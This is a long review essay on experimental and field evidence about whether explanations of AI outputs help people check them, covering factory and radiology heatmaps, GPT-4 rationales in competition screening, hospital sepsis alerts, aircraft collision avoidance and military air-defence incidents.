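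Most of the benefit came from following correct advice more often. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Factory workers with heatmaps made about ten more correct decisions per 200 boards, and only about half a decision of that gain came from handling the AI's errors better. Radiologists raised about 14 false alarms over the 43 healthy X-rays with only the score and about 10 with the heatmap, and they missed the same share of lesions either way. They also rejected slightly less of the wrong advice with heatmaps, though this comparison rests on five X-rays. Only the factory workers both followed more of the correct advice and overruled more of the wrong advice, although Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations help experts do both.

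The heatmaps probably helped because a worker can check the spot they highlight. If the AI suspects a missing component, he can compare that spot with the picture of the faultless board. If the map has highlighted a speck of dust, he can see that too. A score of 70 doesn't show him where to look, so he has to search the whole board. If he finds nothing, he can't tell whether the AI was wrong or he missed something. The highlighted path in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues worked in much the same way.

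The gain was smaller among radiologists, perhaps because a lung lesion is fainter than a missing component. As in Greinecker's Waldo puzzles, a highlight also can't show that the rest of the picture is clear. The AI missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions, and a radiologist who checks only the highlighted area there may find nothing wrong.

Senoner and colleagues expected experts to benefit by comparing the explanation with what they know. But when they repeated the factory task with crowd workers, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points among factory workers. This suggests that the heatmaps helped mainly by saving people the work of searching for the defect. The group without heatmaps had nothing else to show them where the suspected defect was, so a plain circle around it might have worked just as well. The experiments are good evidence for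 showing inspectors where to look, but much weaker evidence for showing them how the AI reached its score.

### A biased model in the hospital

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that makes systematic errors. Clinicians in 13 American states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were image-based, like the radiologists' heatmaps.

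Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the standard model's predictions and explanations than without AI. Predictions from the biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, a change that wasn't statistically significant, and left clinicians about 9 points less accurate than without AI.

On a circuit board, the highlighted spot is usually enough to judge whether the model is right. On a chest X-ray it may not be, because pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the same part of the lung. A highlight there shows a clinician that the model used a relevant area, but not whether its diagnosis is correct. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour calls for better tools that clinicians can understand, but a clearer heatmap would still have this limit.

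Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, apparently this one, in which explanations added only 1.5 points over advice alone. They suggest that the biased predictions lowered participants' trust in the AI, which made its good explanations less helpful. If so, the smaller figure may be more realistic for a hospital, whose staff will also see the model make mistakes.

### Rationales that persuade

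The evidence on written rationales is less favourable. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-purpose projects. In the first round of a global health competition, 228 evaluators decided which of 48 real entries should advance. Some worked without AI, while others saw a recommendation from GPT-4, with or without a written rationale. The rationale was a plausible argument for the recommendation and didn't describe how the model had produced it.

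Evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a matter of judgment, evaluators followed it 12 points more often if they saw a rationale. When the recommendation rested on a factual criterion, the rationale made no difference. This may be because evaluators can look up a fact in the application, while a fluent argument about the quality of an idea is easy to accept and hard to check.

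The effect was the same for the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, so the comparison may not show how health specialists would respond.

Mouse-tracking data suggest that some evaluators examined the advice. Those who clicked more while considering advice to reject on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale. Clicking may not have caused this, since people who already doubted the advice would have had more reason to click.

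More persuasive advice did not lead to better decisions. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that both groups with AI outperformed evaluators working alone, but that rationales brought no improvement over unexplained recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which unexplained recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The versions differ on whether AI with rationales beats no AI, but in both, adding rationales did not improve accuracy.

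Wright also reports that rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel thought should have advanced. The panel had four members, according to Okoone, a technology consultancy. Nobody knows yet which projects would have succeeded. The panel's judgment is a reasonable standard for a first round, but it is weaker than the factory's standard, under which a component is either missing or present.

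Okoone adds that the researchers see a possible use for such rationales in quality control, compliance and fraud detection, where extra caution may be welcome. This would depend on the consequences of a false alarm. A factory may lose little by inspecting a good board twice, but an air traffic controller who stops a safe manoeuvre has to find an alternative.

### Brain scans and a missing comparison

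*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) summarises a trial from *The Lancet Digital Health* with 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians. Each participant looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They worked under three conditions: without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with a prediction plus markings on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

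Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice, partly because the AI is right more often than it is wrong. In 50 scans, it is right 40 times and wrong 10 times. A doctor who rejects a fifth of the right advice loses up to 8 correct decisions, while one who follows half of the wrong advice loses 5. Underreliance can therefore cause more errors in total, even when people are more likely to accept right advice than to reject wrong advice.

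Correct advice with markings raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI, which is the trial's main positive result. For a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. But the comparison combines the effects of the prediction and the markings, so it can't show that the explanation improved accuracy. It also leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong. Yesil reports one direct comparison with the plain prediction, in which participants rated the marked scans as slightly more useful. The markings didn't significantly shorten reading time compared with no AI (1.8 seconds, p = 0.071).

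The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a smaller study that did compare predictions with and without explanations. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant, and some of it could have come from looking at the same scan a third time. If the researchers had compared only the first and last figures, they could have reported a gain of 6 points from "explainable AI", although the explanation contributed at most 0.8 points.

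### Guessing the AI's answer and making the decision

A result can also depend on what the researchers ask people to do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two closely matched experiments with pictures of food. In the first, 183 crowd workers did a proxy task. They saw a plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and guessed whether the AI would say the fat content exceeded a certain percentage. In the second, other crowd workers judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation to help them. The AI was simulated and was wrong about a quarter of the time.

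Both experiments compared two explanations. One showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
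| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the pictures of similar plates when they had to guess the AI's answer (the proxy task), and the ingredient list when they had to decide for themselves (the real task). A designer who relied on the proxy task would therefore have chosen the display that users liked less in the real one. But users caught more errors with that display, so following their preference in the real task would have led to more missed errors. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the four pictures of fries beside the churros made the mistake visible.

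This experiment did find a benefit from explanations. People were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with unexplained recommendations and 74% with explanations, though only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations. Accepting every recommendation would have given about 75%, so explanations seem to have brought people roughly to the level they could have reached without judging the food themselves.

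Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people make the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. The same may be true of the air traffic controllers who commented aloud in Procter and colleagues' study.

### Fraud analysts and peer reviewers

Details of an experiment's design can change its conclusion, even with real professionals and real data. Jesus and colleagues tested explanations with fraud analysts, who decide whether to approve or decline online purchases. The analysts were more accurate with explanations than with the model's score alone. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a design closer to how analysts would use the system, and found no such benefit.

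In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) summarise the second experiment, in which they both took part. The analysts judged past transactions from Feedzai, a fraud detection company, so the researchers knew which were fraudulent. None of the three explanation methods (LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter) improved the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone.

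The choice of measure can affect such a result. Suppose explanations help an analyst stop two more frauds of $20 each but also lead her to decline a genuine order for $500. She makes one more correct decision overall, but the shop probably loses money. An experiment that counts correct decisions would favour the explanations, even though one that counts money might not.

Experiments like this are slow because analysts have to leave their ordinary work to take part. Chen and Talwalkar describe a preliminary test that doesn't require analysts. Researchers train a model on the information an analyst would see, including the explanation, and measure how well it predicts fraud. If the explanation doesn't improve the model's predictions, it is a poor candidate for a study with people. At Feedzai, the test gave the same negative result as the experiment with analysts. It can't replace such experiments,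 because it doesn't imitate how people decide.

A study of peer review from Carnegie Mellon University used ordinary participants instead of professionals. Scientific conference organisers have to match each submitted paper with a suitable reviewer, usually in a hurry. A model suggests candidates, and highlighted phrases might help the organiser choose among them. Working with an expert on peer review, the researchers designed a simpler version of this task in which participants matched a summary to the right article.

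Participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score, though most believed the highlights helped. In one example, rising river levels were the detail that distinguished the right article, but SHAP's highlights didn't make it stand out, so a participant who trusted them could easily have skipped it.

The researchers also built a highlighter for this task, which marked similar phrases in the two documents without explaining the model. People who used it did better than those given only the score and those given standard explanations. Like the factory heatmap, it directed people to evidence they could judge for themselves. This was a proxy task, and Chen and Talwalkar planned more realistic tests, but participants did have to choose the right article rather than guess what the model would choose.

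### When errors are rare

The AI was wrong in 25% of cases in the food experiments and 20% in the brain-scan trial. Researchers make errors this common so that they can measure how people respond to them. If a system were wrong 2% of the time, a participant who judged 50 cases would see one error on average, which is too few. But an explanation that helps when errors are common may not help when they are rare.

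The formula for the value of a check shows how large the difference can be. The unhurried operator from earlier catches half of the wrong advice, rejects 5% of the right advice and is right 70% of the time when working alone. The figures are for 1,000 cases.

| Advice is wrong | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 105 | 10.5 | 9.45 |
| 20% | 70 | 12 | 5.80 |
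| 10% | 35 | 13.5 | 2.15 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 14.3 | 0.33 |
| 2% | 7 | 14.7 | −0.77 |

The operator has the same skill in every row, yet checking gains 9.45 points in the top row and loses 0.77 in the bottom row. Checking breaks even when about 4.1% of the advice is wrong. When 2% is wrong, he would lose slightly even if he caught every error, because he would correct 14 errors and introduce 14.7 new ones. For checking to be worthwhile at his original catch rate, he would have to reject less than 2.4% of the right advice.

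The table treats all errors as equally bad. If correcting one of the system's errors is worth more than about 2.1 times the harm of introducing a new one, checking is worthwhile even at 2%. Catching a missed lung lesion may well be worth that much if the error introduced is an unnecessary second scan. An operator's habits would probably change too. Someone who hasn't seen an error for a month might stop looking for them, or might reject correct advice less often.

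In the factory experiment, the AI was right on 195 of the 200 boards, so a worker who accepted every recommendation would have been right 97.5% of the time. Workers who saw only the AI's score rejected 6.5% of its correct advice, so they were right only about 93% of the time. Workers with heatmaps rejected 1.4% of the correct advice and were right almost 99% of the time, about one point better than the AI alone. When a system is this accurate, an explanation is useful mainly if it stops people from overruling correct advice.

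*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but all the advice in the study was correct. Anything that made clinicians more willing to agree would have improved their scores, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped them judge the advice or only persuaded them to follow it. The paper acknowledges this limit and calls for tests with wrong advice.

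The kind of error matters as well as the number. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that software for finding bleeding in the brain missed 4.1% of the bleeds and raised a false alarm on 12.65% of the scans without one. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a bleed, the software would miss about 4 of them and raise about 114 false alarms. It would be wrong in about 12% of cases, and almost all of its errors would be false alarms. A heatmap can help the radiologist dismiss false alarms, since the radiologist can look at the marked spot and see that there is no blood, but it would do little for the four patients whose bleeds were missed.

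### Incentives, expertise, time and repetition

In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, the factory workers received their normal salary and the radiologists a fixed fee, so nobody earned more for better decisions. Weak incentives may affect how carefully people read. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that some clinicians rushed through its questionnaire, and recommends supervision and better incentives. At work, a wrong decision can injure a patient or end in court, but it isn't obvious whether this makes people more or less likely to follow the system. A doctor might fear blame for overruling a system that was right or for following one that was wrong.

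The same paper used invented patients, and it notes that a clinician would normally see signs such as distress or a change in the skin. Without these signs, explanations may look less useful than they are, because a physician can't check them against a real patient.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations affect experts and novices differently. Crowd workers benefited from the factory heatmaps almost as much as experienced inspectors, and rationales influenced both groups of evaluators equally. But in the brain-scan trial, the less experienced clinicians found the markings especially useful. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in a study of skin disease, the benefits and risks of explanations varied with the user's expertise. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes ten sonographers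 who estimated the age of a pregnancy from images. The AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, but the effect of adding explanations varied from one sonographer to the next. Laypeople are probably an acceptable substitute for professionals in experiments when anyone can see whether the advice is right, as with a missing component, but they are a poor substitute when checking the advice requires training.

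The time limits were loose for most participants. The factory workers had 35 minutes for 200 boards, or about ten seconds each, which matches conditions at the factory, but they typically took five. The radiologists had 42 seconds for each X-ray and took about ten. Six of the 56 workers who started didn't finish in time, and the main analysis leaves them out, although the result was similar when Senoner and colleagues included people they had excluded. Since everyone in an experiment had the same limit, the results can't show whether heatmaps would still help an inspector who had only two seconds. A marked spot seems more likely to help under such a limit than a written rationale.

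Finally, each of these participants used a system only briefly. The factory test lasted at most 35 minutes, and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw nine patients. Someone who uses a system every day learns how often it raises false alarms and may start to treat its explanations differently. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* argues that the value of such a tool depends partly on how often false alarms disrupt the work. In the example with 1,000 patients, 114 of about 210 alarms are false. After three months of finding no blood in more than half of the marked spots, a radiologist may check the next one less carefully, even if the heatmap is good.

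## Field evidence from systems in use

Operators use sepsis alerts, collision-avoidance systems and air-defence batteries repeatedly, with real consequences, but fair comparisons are hard to find. A hospital that installs an AI alert usually also trains its staff, changes who calls whom and watches treatment more closely. If fewer patients die afterwards, any of these changes could be the cause. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the hospital would have to show the same alert with reasons to some staff and without reasons to others. The published studies of TREWS and Sepsis Watch, two well-documented sepsis systems, included no such comparison.

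### Starred measurements at Johns Hopkins

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) checks electronic patient records at five Johns Hopkins hospitals for signs of sepsis. When it raises an alert, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list, without a pop-up or a pager message. A doctor who clicks the icon sees the estimated risks of sepsis and death, the state of any treatment, and the measurements the model used, with stars beside the most important ones. The page then prompts the doctor to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it.

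The stars are a simple feature attribution. The software replaces each value with the population average and ranks the features by how much the predicted risk changes (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*). The worked example of a hospital risk score uses the same comparison with an average patient, but here the doctor sees only the stars, not the numbers.

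*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed TREWS for two years. The system flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits. Clinicians entered a judgment on 53% of these alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. With earlier alert systems, clinicians typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

The clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts on patients who met the study's criteria for sepsis in retrospect. The paper's totals imply that they also confirmed about a quarter of the alerts on other patients. In the terms of the gain formula, they rejected roughly 75% of the wrong alerts and 29% of the right ones. These figures need some caution because the criteria for sepsis depend partly on what doctors order. A doctor who confirms an alert and orders tests and antibiotics may cause the patient to count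 as a sepsis case. The figures also don't show whether the clinicians based their judgments on the stars or on the patient.

Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than the others, after adjustment for differences between patients. Part of this gap comes from how the study defined the groups. The others included patients whose alert a doctor had dismissed, and a doctor who has just decided that a patient doesn't have sepsis has little reason to order antibiotics for it. When the comparison was based on whether a doctor had either confirmed or dismissed the alert within three hours, the gap was 1.12 hours.

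A companion study by Adams and colleagues looked at deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, confirmation of an alert within three hours was associated with 3.3 percentage points lower mortality after adjustment (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. The study did not randomly assign doctors to confirm or ignore alerts, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Henry and colleagues found that doctors dismissed more alerts on patients who were severely ill in general, and such patients are more likely to die however doctors respond to the alert. The adjustment can account for this only as far as the records capture how ill each patient was. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers stood to earn licence revenue from the system.

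Clinicians in the study were less likely to judge an alert promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. On evening and night shifts, they were more likely to dismiss an alert on a patient who did have sepsis, and Henry and colleagues suspect that dismissing it seemed quicker than completing the page. Emergency staff and people who had recently dealt with another alert responded more often and wrongly dismissed fewer alerts. These patterns do not prove a cause, but they resemble the simulator results in which busy operators checked less.

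Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals, who had all used TREWS for at least six months. Other demands on their time limited how much they could explore features such as the importance of each measurement. They didn't think that understanding the system's logic in an individual case would change their decision, and some wrongly believed that it only checked whether values had crossed fixed thresholds. Their trust came from watching the system over months, from colleagues who vouched for it, and from studies of its accuracy. They also relied heavily on seeing the patient.

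That last check was possible because the developers, at the clinicians' request, had set this hospital's version to hold back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This gave doctors somewhat less advance warning but let them verify the alert at the bedside. In Fok and Weld's terms, the later timing made the system easier to verify without any change to the explanation.

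Twenty interviews with established users at one hospital can't show that the stars were useless. People are often wrong about what influences them, and a star beside an abnormal lactate may draw a doctor's attention without her remembering it. A trial could settle this with little effort. If the hospitals had shown the stars on a random half of the 31,591 alerts, they would have had a good chance of detecting a change of about 1.4 percentage points in the share of alerts judged within three hours. The smallest change they could reliably detect would be somewhat larger after allowing for each doctor's habits.

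### A nurse in place of an explanation

The team behind Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, chose not to explain individual predictions. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, report that clinical leaders were willing to give up interpretability for more accurate alerts. Sepsis has many causes but largely the same treatment, so the leaders thought that knowing the model's reasons would change little about what a doctor did.

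The system displays coloured cards on a tablet. A black card means the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, and red, orange and yellow mean high, medium and low risk. The user is a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, who may be far from the emergency department. For each black or red card, she reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat. When the system started, about 14 patients a day met the criteria and about 7 were at high risk.

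The team worked to build trust through testing and contact with staff rather than through explanations of the model. The model ran silently for three months before launch, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the alert threshold. In the last four weeks, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the physicians, who had rarely worked together. Hospital managers wanted statistics, while frontline staff found individual patient cases more convincing. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2019) conclude from this project that interpretability is a limited answer to the problem of accountability and that hospitals have other ways to address it.

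In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The nurses trusted the system and liked its display. The physicians were less enthusiastic, and some wanted to know how and why it had reached a prediction. They asked the nurses, who couldn't answer because the tablet showed no reasons.

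The nurses could offer their own reading of the chart. One described opening a call by mentioning the patient's cough and the tests the physician had already ordered. This explains why the patient might have sepsis, not why the model gave a red card, and a physician can check it. It also takes time. Physicians complained of interruptions, and nurses sometimes waited for more results before calling, which used up some of the time gained by the early warning.

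One physician complained that almost every time they ordered blood cultures, a call from Sepsis Watch followed an hour later. The developers had deliberately included clinicians' actions among the model's inputs because this made it more accurate. If the alert had included a line such as "main reason: blood culture ordered", the physician could have recognised in a second that it reflected their own suspicion. Seeing the same line over hundreds of alerts would have given an engineer grounds to ask how much the model added to what staff already knew.

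This has been a serious problem in another product. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Engineers found this by restricting the data, which requires no explanation method, although an attribution could have suggested the problem.

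Sandhu and colleagues' interviews show that a hospital can use an unexplained model when its output goes through people before a decision is made. They don't show that patients benefited, and four of the 15 interviewees had helped design the program. Before the launch, 51% of Duke's emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. Sendak and colleagues planned to compare these figures with later ones, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the nurses' phone calls.

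### Sepsis alerts compared with ordinary care

Most studies of such systems measure only accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies and found only three that measured what happened once staff used the alerts. One was the TREWS research, and another appears to be *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, which studied two emergency departments before and after they introduced a model. Compliance with the recommended tests and treatments rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported passing the concern on to a doctor in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. This supports the idea that the alerts had an effect, but a department improving for other reasons would show the same pattern.

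The third was a randomised trial in one Thai hospital, which assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to conventional care. Within an hour of arrival, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group had received antibiotics, compared with about 60% in the other group. Because the groups were assigned at random, the alert probably caused the difference. The trial tested the alert as a whole, so it does not show whether staff needed reasons for the alert.

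*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of an alert that used no machine learning. Five Saudi hospitals introduced the alert ward by ward, in random order, in a trial with about 60,000 patients. It went off when a patient had two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15% in relative terms after adjustment. A nurse can see at once why the alert went off and check it with a watch and a blood pressure cuff, so it needs no separate explanation. However, the trial can't show whether the rule's simplicity helped, because it compared the alert with no alert, not with a more accurate model whose reasons nobody could see.

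### What clinicians and AI experts ask for

The clinicians at Johns Hopkins and Duke were discussing one system at each site. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, November 2026) looks more broadly at decision support in Dutch healthcare. It reanalyses 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts about the information users of such systems need. The clinicians emphasised how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance measures.

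For a sepsis alert, a technical description might give the model's sensitivity, and guidance on acting might say which test to order next and when to look at the patient again. An explanation of the score would not provide either kind of information. The clinicians also learned how a system behaved by trying it out, relied largely on their institutions to judge whether to trust it, and said they had little legal or organisational support for dealing with its errors.

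The division is less clear in the other interviews. A physician who used TREWS wanted to know which patients the developers had trained and validated the model on, the kind of technical information that Mingels associates with the experts. That question can be answered once, in a training session, whereas "what should I do now?" comes up with every alert. Sixteen interviews can show that the two groups have different priorities, but not how common these are or whether clinicians who receive the guidance they ask for make better decisions.

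### Collision avoidance: orders without reasons

A doctor can leave a sepsis alert for an hour. A pilot has seconds to follow the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry as a last defence when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS questions the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates the time left before the closest approach. In the simplest case, this is

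time left = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners 8.75 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will meet in 35 seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) describes the following sequence at cruising height.

| Seconds before closest approach | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 48 | A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns amber on the display |
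| About 35 | A voice gives an order such as "Climb, climb" and the instruments mark the vertical speed to fly |
| About 30 | The pilot should have started the manoeuvre |

At lower altitudes, TCAS may issue an order only 15 seconds before the aircraft are closest. If it later strengthens or reverses the order, the pilot has about 2.5 seconds to react instead of five. The display shows where the other aircraft is and whether it is climbing or descending, but not why the pilot should climb rather than descend.

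Besides the lack of time, the need for coordination is an argument against giving pilots an explanation. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio link to have one aircraft climb and the other descend. A pilot who works out his own solution, even a sensible one, can fly into the other aircraft's escape route.

On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend, and seven seconds later their collision avoidance system (TCAS) ordered a climb. The co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller. The crew of an approaching Boeing obeyed their own TCAS order to descend, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The German investigators' report (2004) also lists incomplete and partly contradictory international and national rules on TCAS among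 the causes.

A short reason, such as "Other aircraft descending", might have helped this crew by telling them something the controller didn't know. The International Civil Aviation Organization instead changed the procedure, so that pilots must follow the TCAS order even when a controller says the opposite. Crews now know before the flight which instruction to follow, and they can practise in a simulator until the response is automatic. Engineers made a similar choice in TCAS version 7.1, replacing "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off" because some pilots had responded the wrong way to the earlier wording.

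Trained pilots don't always comply with TCAS orders. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes radar recordings of pilots' responses to climb orders around Boston. Only 13% of responses were as prompt and as strong as TCAS assumes. Another 63% were in the right direction but slower or weaker, and 24% were in the opposite direction. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to climb, but radar can't record what pilots thought. The recordings also come from one area nearly 20 years ago. They include no group of pilots who were given reasons for the orders, so they can't show whether an explanation would have raised compliance. They do show that a short order from a certified system isn't enough to secure it. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can now fly the manoeuvre itself, which removes the delay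 without the need to persuade the pilot.

Its successor, ACAS X, puts even more of the reasoning where the pilot can't see it. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how engineers give a cost to each bad outcome: a very high one to a near-collision, and lower ones to an unnecessary alert or a reversed order. A computer then works out, long before any flight, the expected cost J of each order a in each situation s:

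J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of J(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost, and P is the chance that situation s′ comes next, allowing for a pilot who responds late or not at all. The results go into a large table. In flight, the system estimates where the aircraft are, accounts for uncertainty in that estimate, and picks the order with the lowest expected cost.

ACAS X tells a pilot to climb because climbing had a lower expected cost than descending. That explanation is no use to the pilot, but it is useful to engineers, who can run the table through millions of simulated encounters and look for orders that make things worse. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved in which situations an order is safe under stated assumptions, then found cases in which a version of ACAS X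 gave an order that conflicted with the proof. Before a system flies, certification objectives require evidence about its behaviour, and pilots rely on that evidence whenever they obey an order without asking why.

Unexplained orders suit collision avoidance in the cockpit because the task is narrow. It has few possible orders, a physical model that engineers understand well, and one outcome that everybody wants to avoid. A sepsis model has none of these advantages, so the success of unexplained orders in the cockpit is weak evidence for using unexplained alerts on a hospital ward.

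### Patriot and other military systems

The Patriot air-defence system gave its crews about as little time to decide, and less assurance that it was right. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both of its crew. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The system sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

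The board found that the criteria for classifying a track as such a missile were very broad, and that the crew's training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of nearby aircraft. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped only because the threat was false, since a crew facing a real missile would have lost its chance to fire.

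It is unclear whether an explanation would have saved the Tornado. A message such as "Classified as a missile from speed and descent; no reply to challenge" might have raised doubt in an operator who knew that returning jets also descend fast and that their equipment can fail. It could equally have sounded like two good reasons to fire. A view of the routes that friendly aircraft were using would have given the operators evidence independent of the system's classification, which an explanation of that classification could not provide.

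Ten days later, another Patriot engagement destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. The force had faced nine ballistic missile engagements, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false threats, compared with nine real ones. A crew trained mainly on real threats has little practice in distinguishing them from false ones.

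Correct information on a screen isn't enough either. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft as climbing, while men at the consoles reported that it was descending towards them. The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Data contradicting the reports were available, but nobody under that pressure pieced them together.

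Inquiries like these can establish what a crew saw and when, often to the second. Because they start from a disaster, they don't count the times a crew saw a similar display and correctly held fire. They can identify missing information and bad training, but can't estimate how many deaths a different display would prevent.

There is less evidence about newer systems. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although the officers understood that the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. The military disputed the account, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had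 to examine each target independently. If the officer's description is accurate, his check could not detect when the software had marked a man who had no connection with any armed group.

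## Regulators' guidance on explanations for engineers and operators

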